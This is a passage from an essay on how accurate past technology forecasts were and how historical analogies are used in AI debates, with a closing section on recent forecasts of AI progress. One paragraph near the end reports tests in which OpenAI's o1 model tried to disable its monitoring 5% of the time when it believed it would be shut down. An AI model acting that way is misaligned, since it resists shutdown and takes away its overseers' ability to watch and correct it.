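Muehlhauser (2016) explains Albright's method in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Eight judges with scientific backgrounds separately rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener were thinking. Albright counted a forecast as correct if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

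The judges gave their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers, and their worst to those of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap defence against missiles. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while in no other field were much more than half correct. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing and communication equipment had been getting better and cheaper for years, so forecasters could extend the trend.

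Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than their results justified. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. This is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser used the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, to check what they meant. The book describes these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between five to one against and five to one in favour, or a probability between 17% and 83%. If everything on the first list was more likely than that, each item should have had a probability above 83%.

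The two men also said they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, so they might have objected to this test. But a list of "very likely" innovations seems to be a set of predictions.

### Kott and Perconti on military forecasts

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported the highest success rate. It covered 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sets of writings, mostly from the 1990s, including a magazine article, an army study and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts within their expertise from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average rating was 0.76.

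A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically advanced country had a tested system, even if no army used it widely. This is a reasonable test of whether a device exists, but it is easy to pass. The list also contained opposing forecasts. One writer expected an aircraft to carry an electromagnetic gun and another expected no aircraft or ground vehicle to have one, so one of them was almost certain to be right. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared but that nobody on their list had predicted. This limitation is more serious, because such a surprise could be worse for an army than a failed forecast.

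Forecasts about information technology again did better than the rest. Those about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only the forecasting method and time horizon had a significant effect. They also noticed that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

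Three teams with different judges have found the same advantage for computing, so it is one of the better-supported results in this research. But all three may be measuring the same long fall in the price of computing, so the advantage could disappear if the price stopped falling.

### The Open Philanthropy study

Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), to learn how far it could rely on long-range forecasts when choosing what to fund. The study drew on 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Year 2000*, United Nations projections and *The Limits to Growth*. Analysts extracted 769 forecasts made for at least ten years ahead and were able to check 435.

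Mullins, who had also worked on Fye's study, used the same rule as before. A forecast succeeded if the event happened early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

Forecasters who extended a measured trend were right 48% of the time, and panels of experts only 16%. This fits Albright's explanation, but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, which may simply have been a bad one.

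The figures do not support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat random guessing. The imaginary guesser in the study picks a date between 1 and 36 years ahead for an event that happens at a random time within 59 years. This guesser is right 21% of the time. The statistical test could only detect methods that did significantly worse than this. None did, but that does not show that they all did better, and the expert panels scored slightly lower than the guesser.

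Mullins also reports that forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and Fye and colleagues found the same. But Mullins could measure an error in timing only if the event had happened, so the result covers 236 forecasts and leaves out 187, most of which predicted something that still had not happened years later. Counting those would make forecasters look considerably more optimistic about how soon things would happen.

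### Why the success rates cannot be averaged

| Study | Forecasts | Scored by | How far ahead | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | 1,556 | Wise | Varied | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 | Eight technical experts | 33 years | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Analysts | Up to 10 years | 38 to 39% |
| Fye and colleagues, same sample | | Analysts | 11 years or more | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Ten army scientists | About 20 to 30 years | 76% |
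| Mullins | 435 | Analysts | 10 years or more | 35% |

The studies differ in what they count as a forecast and as a success, so their average success rate of about 40% means very little.

The measured success rate evidently depends a great deal on which documents the forecasts come from, even when the rule for judging them is the same. Fye and colleagues used the 30% rule and found that 14% of long-range technology forecasts succeeded. Mullins applied the same rule to long-range technology forecasts from other documents and got 37%.

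In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed this research for Open Philanthropy and concluded that he could learn little of value from it. One problem is vague wording, which forced analysts to guess what the forecasters meant. The 1964 RAND report predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define "reliable". It also predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, though Mullins points out that the bazooka dates from 1942.

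Precise forecasts can be hard to score too. In 1972 one team expected carbon dioxide in the air to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast would pass under the 30% rule, which allows an error of eight years on a forecast made 28 years ahead, but it would fail if held to its exact date.

Muehlhauser's other main objections are that a success rate ignores how confident forecasters were and how hard their questions were. Being right half the time is poor for someone who claimed to be 90% sure but fine for someone who claimed 50%, and few forecasters said how sure they were. Anyone can also score well with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. To measure difficulty, researchers would need to know what ordinary educated people expected at the time, or what a simple extension of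 past trends would have predicted. For most old forecasts they have neither, and Muehlhauser does not find comparison with a random guesser a convincing substitute.

Finally, readers are more likely to keep and reread forecasts that turned out well. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Perfection* (2007) reports that about 80% of H. G. Wells's predictions of 1901 proved at least partly right. Wells may have been unusually good, but few people would score the predictions of a forgotten writer who got everything wrong. Wise's collection is less open to this objection because it is so large, although it too contains only forecasts that somebody printed and a library kept.

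The studies suggest that a government should usually expect a confident prediction of a particular device, made twenty or more years ahead, to come true late or prove wrong, unless the prediction extends a trend that people have already measured for years.

### Warnings and false alarms

People may act on a warning and prevent the harm it predicted, so accuracy is not always the right standard for judging it. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* argues that a forecast succeeds if people who use it make better decisions than they would have made without it. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can observe the decisions people would otherwise have made.

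The best-known study of warnings is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes. The first, in 2001, covers 14 cases, including asbestos, CFCs and mad cow disease. The second, in 2013, adds about 20 more, including leaded petrol. Some of the delays between warning and action were very long. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last types of asbestos until 1999.

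These histories are good evidence that officials can have a credible warning for decades and not act on it. They can't show how often warnings prove right, because the agency chose hazards that had turned out to be real. The editors of the first volume were aware of this problem and invited people from industry to propose false alarms for the book. They found none they considered solid enough, though they mentioned the year 2000 computer problem as a possible candidate.

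In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to count false alarms. Hansen, Tickner and a colleague had searched the literature on regulation and interviewed specialists, looking for anything that somebody had called a false alarm. They collected 88 cases. To qualify as a genuine one, a case had to involve a government that took precautionary action which later evidence showed to be unnecessary. Only four qualified:

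- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- American action against saccharin, a sweetener that caused tumours in rats
- restrictions on irradiated food
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize

The first of these led the United States to vaccinate more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine appears to have given several hundred of them a paralysing nerve disease.

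Hansen and Tickner put the other 84 cases into several groups, including real risks, questions scientists had not yet settled, cases where no government had regulated anything, and cases where reducing one risk had increased another. They concluded that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that officials wrongly ignored, and that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking precautions.

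The count does not establish the first half of that conclusion, though the second half may be right. The definition leaves out every alarm that officials heard and sensibly ignored. It would exclude the 1960s fear of mass unemployment, because no government restricted the machines. It also treats unsettled cases as if they were not false alarms, though some may turn out to be. Four out of 88 is the share of critics' complaints that held up, not the share of warnings that were false.

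Critics of precaution have made the same kind of selection, favouring the opposite conclusion. Around 2011 Armstrong and his colleague Kesten Green, who considered the alarm about global warming unfounded, looked for similar alarms in the past. They found 71 candidates, kept 26, and reported as a preliminary finding that all the alarming forecasts had been false. The 26 include lead in petrol, asbestos, CFCs and mad cow disease, all of which the European Environment Agency presents as real dangers that governments recognised too late.

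The agency's argument is much stronger on lead and asbestos, which have killed a great many people. But the comparison shows how much a count of false alarms depends on who does the counting. Neither side started from a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known, which an official would need to judge how far to trust the next warning.

### Are social effects harder to predict than devices?

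Many people who write about technology believe that inventions are easier to foresee than their effects on society. The historian Jill Lepore illustrated this in *The New Yorker* with *Toward the Year 2018*, a collection of forecasts from 1968. She thought that most of the machines the contributors expected had arrived, but with very different consequences from the ones they expected. At least one contributor was an exception. Pool, who later led the telephone study, wrote that a researcher in 2018 would be able to combine people's shopping, school and social security records at a console, and asked whether the law would allow it.

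Of the large studies described here, only Wise's tested the belief directly, and its results support the belief. Later researchers mostly scored only forecasts about devices. Kott and Perconti, for instance, left out their sources' forecasts about how armies would fight, though they thought many of them "exceptionally prescient".

Wise's result could also arise if forecasters understood society as well as they understood machines, because a forecast of an effect usually comes true only if the device arrives and then has that effect. Suppose forecasters are right about half of all devices and, when a device does arrive, about half of its effects. Only a quarter of their forecasts about effects will come true. A fairer test would count only the effects of devices that people built and used.

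Mullins's study offers some indirect evidence, because it scored forecasts about society as well as technology. Forecasters were right less than 20% of the time about the economy, 37% about technology and 41% about population. (The counts by subject add up to five fewer successes than the study's other tables, but the economy would come last even if all five were about the economy.) In a much smaller study that Kott and Perconti describe, forecasters in 1981 predicted which of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years. They were right about 13, compared with about nine expected from tossing a coin.

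Some social changes are slow and well measured, so it is probably too simple to say that social effects are harder to predict. Most of the adults of 2000 were already alive in 1980, and a forecaster could count them. The economy and the way people will use a new device depend far more on decisions that people have not yet made. Similarly, the weavers' loss of work and the nuclear arms race were easier to foresee than the social media feed because employers and governments already had strong motives to do what the forecasters expected, while the companies that would build the feed did not yet exist.

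## How the AI debate uses these cases

People who argue about AI usually pick one historical case, such as electricity or the atomic bomb, and suggest that AI will follow the same course. They seldom cite success rates from hundreds of old forecasts. The sleepwalking claim is often an argument from a single case. Ethics Unwrapped urges people not to sleepwalk through the arrival of AI. In February 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer made much the same charge, without using the word, when he compared the moment to the last weeks before Covid-19 spread.

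Yet few technologies have arrived with so many warnings. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in 2023 that alarm bells over AI were "deafening" and "loudest from the developers who designed it" (quoted in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). A society that regularly hears such warnings is not sleepwalking in Winner's sense. If it comes to harm, it will more likely be because officials did not believe the warnings or did not act on them.

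### How to test an analogy

Any two technologies share some features and differ in others, so a list of similarities proves little. The important thing is whether the cause of the earlier outcome is also present now. A reader can check this in three steps:

1. Name the feature of the old case that caused the outcome. "AI is like electricity" names no cause, but "firms had to rebuild their factories before electricity paid off" does.
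2. Check that the old case really had this feature and that AI has it too.
3. Look for a case that had the feature but turned out the other way. If there is one, something else must have contributed to the outcome, and AI may or may not share it.

The third step guards against the selection effect, because it sends the reader to cases that the person making the argument left out.

### Electricity and slow diffusion

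In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) writes that the fundamental question is whether AI is normal. He takes the word from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They mean that people should treat AI as a powerful tool that spreads gradually, not as a new species. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

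Narayanan and Kapoor expanded on this in September 2025 in a guide for their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. In their account, developers build a model and then turn it into a product, users learn to work with it, and finally organisations and laws change. They argue that benefits and harms arise mainly in the last two stages, which take longest, so governments have time to respond even if the models improve quickly. They advise governments to prepare for surprises instead of trying to predict them, much as Collingridge did.

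In a conversation published by O'Reilly, Narayanan uses the electric factory as an example of slow adaptation. The comparison with AI should therefore be tested on how hard it is to reorganise work. David gave three reasons why factories were slow to adapt, and they apply to AI to different degrees.

| Cause of the delay in factories | Counterpart in AI | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Old factories still worked and cost too much to scrap | Established routines, contracts, software and rules about who is liable | Partial |
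| Cheap power came about 35 years after the first central stations | Anyone can use a leading model for about $20 a month, often from the day of its release | None |
| Architects and engineers had to learn a new kind of design | Managers must learn which tasks to hand over and how to check the results | Close |

The first row matters most. A law firm can abandon its old way of working more cheaply than a factory owner could, because it has no building to knock down. But rules can be harder to change than buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. Even Shumer, who expects rapid change, thinks regulation and legal responsibility will slow it in some professions (*Something big is happening in AI*, 2026).

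The third step is to find cases where people had to reorganise their work but did so quickly. Working from home spread quickly once the pandemic closed offices. Cotton growers in the Southeast had to change how they weeded their crop as well as how they picked it, yet they mechanised within about a decade once machine picking was cheap enough. So the need to reorganise causes a long delay only while the old way remains possible and profitable. With AI, the delay could be short in any trade where new firms, which have no old routines to change, can undercut established ones.

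The analogy is therefore a fair reason to expect slow gains in hospitals, courts and large established companies, but a poor basis for predicting harms that require no reorganisation. A person can form an attachment to a chatbot, for example, without any firm reorganising. The guide itself says that chatbot companions and "AI psychosis", in which chatbots appear to worsen users' delusions, surprised most observers.

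Narayanan and Kapoor also offered evidence that people were adopting AI slowly. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are now too old to settle how fast people are adopting AI.

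Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute the inference from "gradual" to "normal". The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls it a non sequitur because effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, mainly emphasizes recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles are in law and institutions, so better-designed AI would not remove them. This reply is convincing for hospitals but less so for AI companies, which can use their own models for research as soon as they work and have few of the old routines and outside rules that slow other organizations.

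Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, which they thought was nowhere close in 2025. By February 2026, Shumer said that AI could already help to create self-improving systems, according to Wikipedia's article *Something Big Is Happening*. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* says Narayanan would also revise his view substantially if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. He deserves credit for naming a result that would count against his view, though people could disagree about what "fairly general" means.

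### The Industrial Revolution

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects, and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones in how it spreads. In the industrial comparison, AI automates routine thinking as earlier machines automated spinning and weaving. Average work becomes very cheap, the best individual work keeps its price, and everyone in between loses. Makrehchi expects long-run growth, with painful shocks on the way.

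He argues that institutions will eventually bring AI under control because they have always done so with past upheavals. He writes that history "offers no examples of true singularities", meaning changes so abrupt that existing laws and institutions stop working. His list of past upheavals weakens the argument. It includes the exchange of crops, people and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492, which he says states and markets absorbed. European states and markets did, but most of the population of the Americas died. Studying only the institutions that survived makes institutions in general look more adaptable than they are.

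Makrehchi does propose five signs that AI has broken with the past:

- Simple trends stop predicting how well new models perform.
- AI systems improve their own training without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it.
- Computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress.
- Labour markets, schools and laws are overwhelmed within months, instead of adapting within years.

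The list is useful because it defines in advance what would count as evidence. But the last sign does not cover the case of the handloom weavers. Parliament received their petitions for three decades while most of their trade disappeared. It was not overwhelmed within months, but it did not adapt within years either.

Economists who study automation ask more narrowly whether displaced workers will find other jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson concluded that for the weavers, this depended on new kinds of work. Shumer argues that AI removes this option. A factory worker could retrain for an office job, he says, but AI is a general substitute for mental work: "Whatever you retrain for, it's improving at that too." A reviewer made nearly the same point in 1966 by comparing workers to horses.

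This is the right kind of argument, because Shumer identifies the cause of past recoveries and claims that it is now missing. His evidence is weaker. He describes leaving an AI system to build an app and finding it finished when he returned four hours later, but in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón objects that nearly all of Shumer's evidence is personal. Shumer also concedes that robots cannot yet do most physical work, so people could move into those jobs for a while, though probably at lower pay.

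Acemoglu, writing in 2024, expected much smaller effects. Fisher and Severini explain that he distinguished easy tasks, where anyone can tell whether the result is right, from hard ones such as management. For hard tasks, AI learns mainly from records of what people did, so he doubted it would outperform them. He also refused to forecast more than ten years ahead. His estimate depends on which tasks count as easy and which as hard, and improvements in the models have since changed that division.

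### The China shock

Some people who worry about jobs prefer to compare AI to a surge in trade rather than to an earlier technology. Economists use the term "China shock" for the rapid growth of American imports from China, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas and found that those whose factories competed with Chinese goods lost jobs, and that few of the people affected moved away to find work. In 2016 Acemoglu, Autor and three colleagues estimated that the United States had lost 2 to 2.4 million jobs to this competition between 1999 and 2011. Employment in the worst-hit places was still depressed in 2019.

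If AI follows the pattern of trade with China, the country as a whole would gain, but a minority would suffer heavy, lasting losses. The analogy is a good answer to anyone who assumes that workers soon adjust, since many economists wrongly assumed this about trade with China.

The comparison with the China shock is weakest on geography. A furniture town could lose its main employer, and its shops and restaurants would then lose their customers. Office jobs are mostly in cities with many kinds of employer. In the contrary case of the telephone operators, other work in their cities grew enough to replace the jobs that automatic exchanges removed. AI would therefore resemble the China shock most closely in a town that depends on a few employers of one kind, such as call centres. If Shumer is right that AI will improve at everything at once, even a varied city offers little protection, and the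 comparison understates the disruption.

### Nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four problem areas.

| Problem area | Nuclear history used | Typical lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Szilard's secrecy, Soviet spying, the Baruch Plan | Start safety research early, because secrets leak. Do not expect rivals to accept a plan that preserves one country's lead |
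| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Rivals may hold back if each can sabotage the other's most dangerous projects |
| International institutions | Inspections and arms control treaties | Monitor the chips needed to train AI, as inspectors monitor uranium |
| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power stations | Make developers show that risks are below a fixed limit |

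These works most often liken AI to earlier technologies in the scale of its danger, and they infer that controls designed for one catastrophic technology will suit another. That inference is weakest where the controls depended on physical materials. Advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make, but they are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. And once somebody releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can copy them without limit, which is impossible with uranium. Mauricio Baker, one author in the review, still thinks inspections could work if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods early.

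Deterrence has a similar difficulty. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues call their version "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country would not try to gain dominance through AI because rivals could attack its data centres. But each side would have to notice when the other began to try, and a training run is much harder to notice than a missile launch.

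Hatz accepts that AI differs from nuclear weapons in many ways, including its civilian uses, its private developers and the lack of agreement about its risks. She argues that the analogy is still valuable because it provides concepts for discussing rivalry, helps identify policies that will not work, and makes bold proposals respectable.

She is partly right. The differences alone are enough to show that an inspection agency designed for uranium would struggle with software. But most warnings, like recommendations, apply to AI only if the cause of the past outcome is also present. The Baruch Plan failed partly because inspections would have exposed Soviet secrets and because Stalin wanted his own bomb. Whether its failure is a warning about AI depends on whether inspecting AI projects would expose similar secrets and whether today's governments are as determined to have their own AI. The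 bold plans of 1946 show that serious people once discussed international ownership of a technology, but they don't show that it can work.

The review cannot show how useful the analogy is, because Hatz left out works that made no recommendation for AI. Most of the 43 authors she included had already found nuclear history worth applying. They are also all studying the same single case, a limitation that Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge in their own work.

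### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academic leaders for advice on regulating AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written in response, draws on three cases.

Two of the cases involve companies that knew more than they admitted. Tobacco firms' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for campaigns to make the science look unsettled. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83%, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that AI companies should publish what they know about risks and let outsiders check it. They add that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

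The weakest step in the argument is the one from disclosure to action. Even without the companies' files, the public had strong evidence against smoking by the early 1950s, published by independent scientists. Yet the first American rule, a mild warning on the packet, came only in 1966. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that transparency is not enough on its own. AI companies also cannot disclose what they do not know, and nobody has measured the long-term effects of a product that changes every few months.

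The third step of the test strengthens their case for outside checks. CFC manufacturers also had a commercial reason to dispute the danger of their product, but governments acted fairly early. An important difference was that two university chemists could work out the harm from published chemistry, without the manufacturers' help. Researchers outside AI companies often need the companies' permission to study the most advanced models properly, which is a good reason for laws that guarantee access.

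The internet is the report's example of a missed opportunity. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, although researchers in the 1970s were already warning about computer security. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the network, but it copied itself out of control and affected 5 to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses remained, and by then the design was difficult to change.

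The internet's insecurity illustrates well why late control is hard, but the lesson "build in safety early" assumes that people can tell which early choices will matter. A more secure internet might also have cost more and spread more slowly, so the insecurity was not pure loss. The report's figures for that loss are hard to reconcile. It puts the annual cost of the missed opportunity to the United States at millions of dollars, but consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions at least.

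### The weeks before Covid-19

Shumer's essay drew more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia. It opens by recalling February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. About three weeks later, everyone's life had changed. Shumer thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase and will have much bigger effects than the pandemic. He advises people to pay for the best models, practise for an hour a day and save money.

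His critics mainly object that AI does not spread like a virus. Pavón writes that Covid spread regardless of human institutions, while AI has to pass through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and organisational inertia. TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, adds that Covid threatened everyone at once, whereas AI will probably affect one industry after another. The summary also cites a month in which the United States added twice as many jobs as forecasters expected, but one month's figure is weak evidence against a prediction about the next one to five years.

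In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) criticize the effect of the comparison more than its accuracy. They say that opening with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict a tool that could help them. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong.

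Coogan, one of the talk show's hosts, recalls in *AI Is Not Covid* that people in technology grasped the danger of Covid early because they were used to exponential curves. Each infected person infected more than one other, so cases kept doubling without anyone deciding that they should. AI, by contrast, has improved mostly because companies chose to spend more on chips and research, and they could choose to stop. Its progress would resemble infection only if AI improved itself, so that each advance helped to cause the next. The comparison with Covid therefore depends on the same disputed claim as the criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor.

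The swine flu of 1976 is a contrary case, because it also alarmed experts but never became an epidemic. Someone who remembers only Covid in 2020 will conclude that early alarms about a virus are usually right.

### Three ways AI may be different

People who think historical comparisons understate the danger usually point to AI's speed, its developers' warnings, and systems that can act on their own.

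People who argue that AI is spreading unusually fast often cite a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a social network is of little use until a person's friends join, and that Netflix required a subscription. The game Pokémon Go grew about as fast as ChatGPT. A year after reaching 100 million users, ChatGPT apparently had only about 200 million. But Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that a new AI capability can reach everyone on the same day, whereas early internet users gained access and learned gradually as prices fell. They think this makes adoption feel much faster than it is. Same-day access also gives officials less time to notice a harm that comes with the first use.

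Scientists and inventors have warned about their own work before. Szilard warned about the bomb, the Rust brothers about their cotton picker and Berg about his own experiments. Szilard and the Rusts kept building, partly because they expected others to do so anyway. It seems new for leaders of the biggest AI companies to warn the public while competing to sell the product.

This makes their warnings harder to judge. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who says some executives want regulation because it would protect them from new competitors. From the opposite side, the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Warning that a product could be dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Berg's warning was more convincing in this respect because he gave up experiments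 he wanted to do.

The third and most serious difference is that AI systems can pursue goals, which no steam engine or dynamo did. Bommasani and colleagues cite early tests in which OpenAI's o1 model, when led to believe that its operators would shut it down, tried to disable its monitoring mechanism 5% of the time. They did not think such results showed an immediate danger. The Morris worm is a partial precedent, since it spread against its author's wishes and he could not stop it. But the worm repeated fixed instructions, which engineers could study to write a defence, whereas an AI agent can try another method when the first one fails. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can control such systems from outside by limiting what they have the power to do, even if nobody can guarantee what they will try. The history of steam, electricity and cars cannot settle whether this is right, because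 those machines did not pursue goals.

### The sceptics' case against AGI forecasts

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task, depend more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. They call those who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". In their view, the two camps differ over three questions:

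- Can something that is not alive be intelligent, and could people tell if it were?
- Over what length of time can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will progress speed up, stay steady or slow down?

Long historical curves are easy to misuse because anyone can make one show acceleration by choosing which events to put on it. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams derived a general law of acceleration from the growth of coal production, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extends a similar curve back to the Big Bang and forward to a predicted merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s.

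Sceptics have drawn misleading curves too. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's main opponent, believes growth always levels off. In 2005 he used an S-shaped curve to estimate that internet use in the United States would settle at about 72% of the population, but it is now around 92%. Economists offer better evidence of a slowdown. One study found that the productivity of research halves roughly every 13 years, so each new advance takes more researchers than the last. This could slow AI progress unless AI comes to do much of the research.

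Fisher and Severini also doubt the expert surveys that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. Only 31% of the people approached replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences the organisers had run. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi object to the tone of much writing on AGI, which treats it less as a technology than as a magic substance that will dissolve human institutions.

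These criticisms of Kurzweil are fair, but they do not refute AGI forecasts in general. Fisher and Severini go too far in saying that anyone who expects AGI soon must argue that technology as a whole will keep progressing exponentially. A forecaster needs to show only that AI will keep improving for some years, and can do so using recent measurements of AI, without any theory of history. Mullins found that forecasts of this kind did better than others, though they still failed about half the time.

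They also set the standard of proof too high for a government deciding what to do. They stress that the strongest version of the transformationalist view requires absolute certainty, but a government can justify precautions with much less. An official who thinks AGI has a one in five chance of arriving within ten years has reason to take some inexpensive precautions, even if she expects the sceptics to be right.

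Their best point is that believing a forecast can help make it come true. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, and that race may produce it, much as fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States to build one.

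## How far AI is being prepared for, 2023 to December 2026

Panels of forecasters now regularly publish dated, numerical predictions about AI, so researchers can score them without having to guess what the wording meant.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) describes a late-2025 survey in which AI experts predicted how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented that this was a small basis for the conclusion, because the test then used only 15 problems and 33% meant five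 correct answers.

Other forecasts have missed in the same direction. The second row below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the last four come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

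| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
| Longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
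| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Year AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in 2024) | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet validated it |

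One early result doesn't prove a forecast wrong. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems with a $1 million prize each. A solution in 2026 would be consistent with that forecast. But when most of the wrong forecasts underestimate progress, the forecasters were probably too cautious.

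Todd argued in 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, so a finding that almost everyone expected progress to be too slow favors his position. But he counts his own forecasts among the failures, and gives two reasons for them. Progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters did not know whether the faster trend would last. He also misread how test scores rise. If a system's score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who looks only at the two-point gain will greatly underestimate later gains.

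The same experts thought AGI was a long way off. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If so, the median date was 2050, with a one in four chance of 2039 or earlier. The experts had underestimated AI's progress on tests, which is a reason to expect an earlier date. But this definition of AGI is about doing people's jobs, and forecasts about jobs have often predicted change too soon.

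### Forecasts that ran too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) calls this advice premature.

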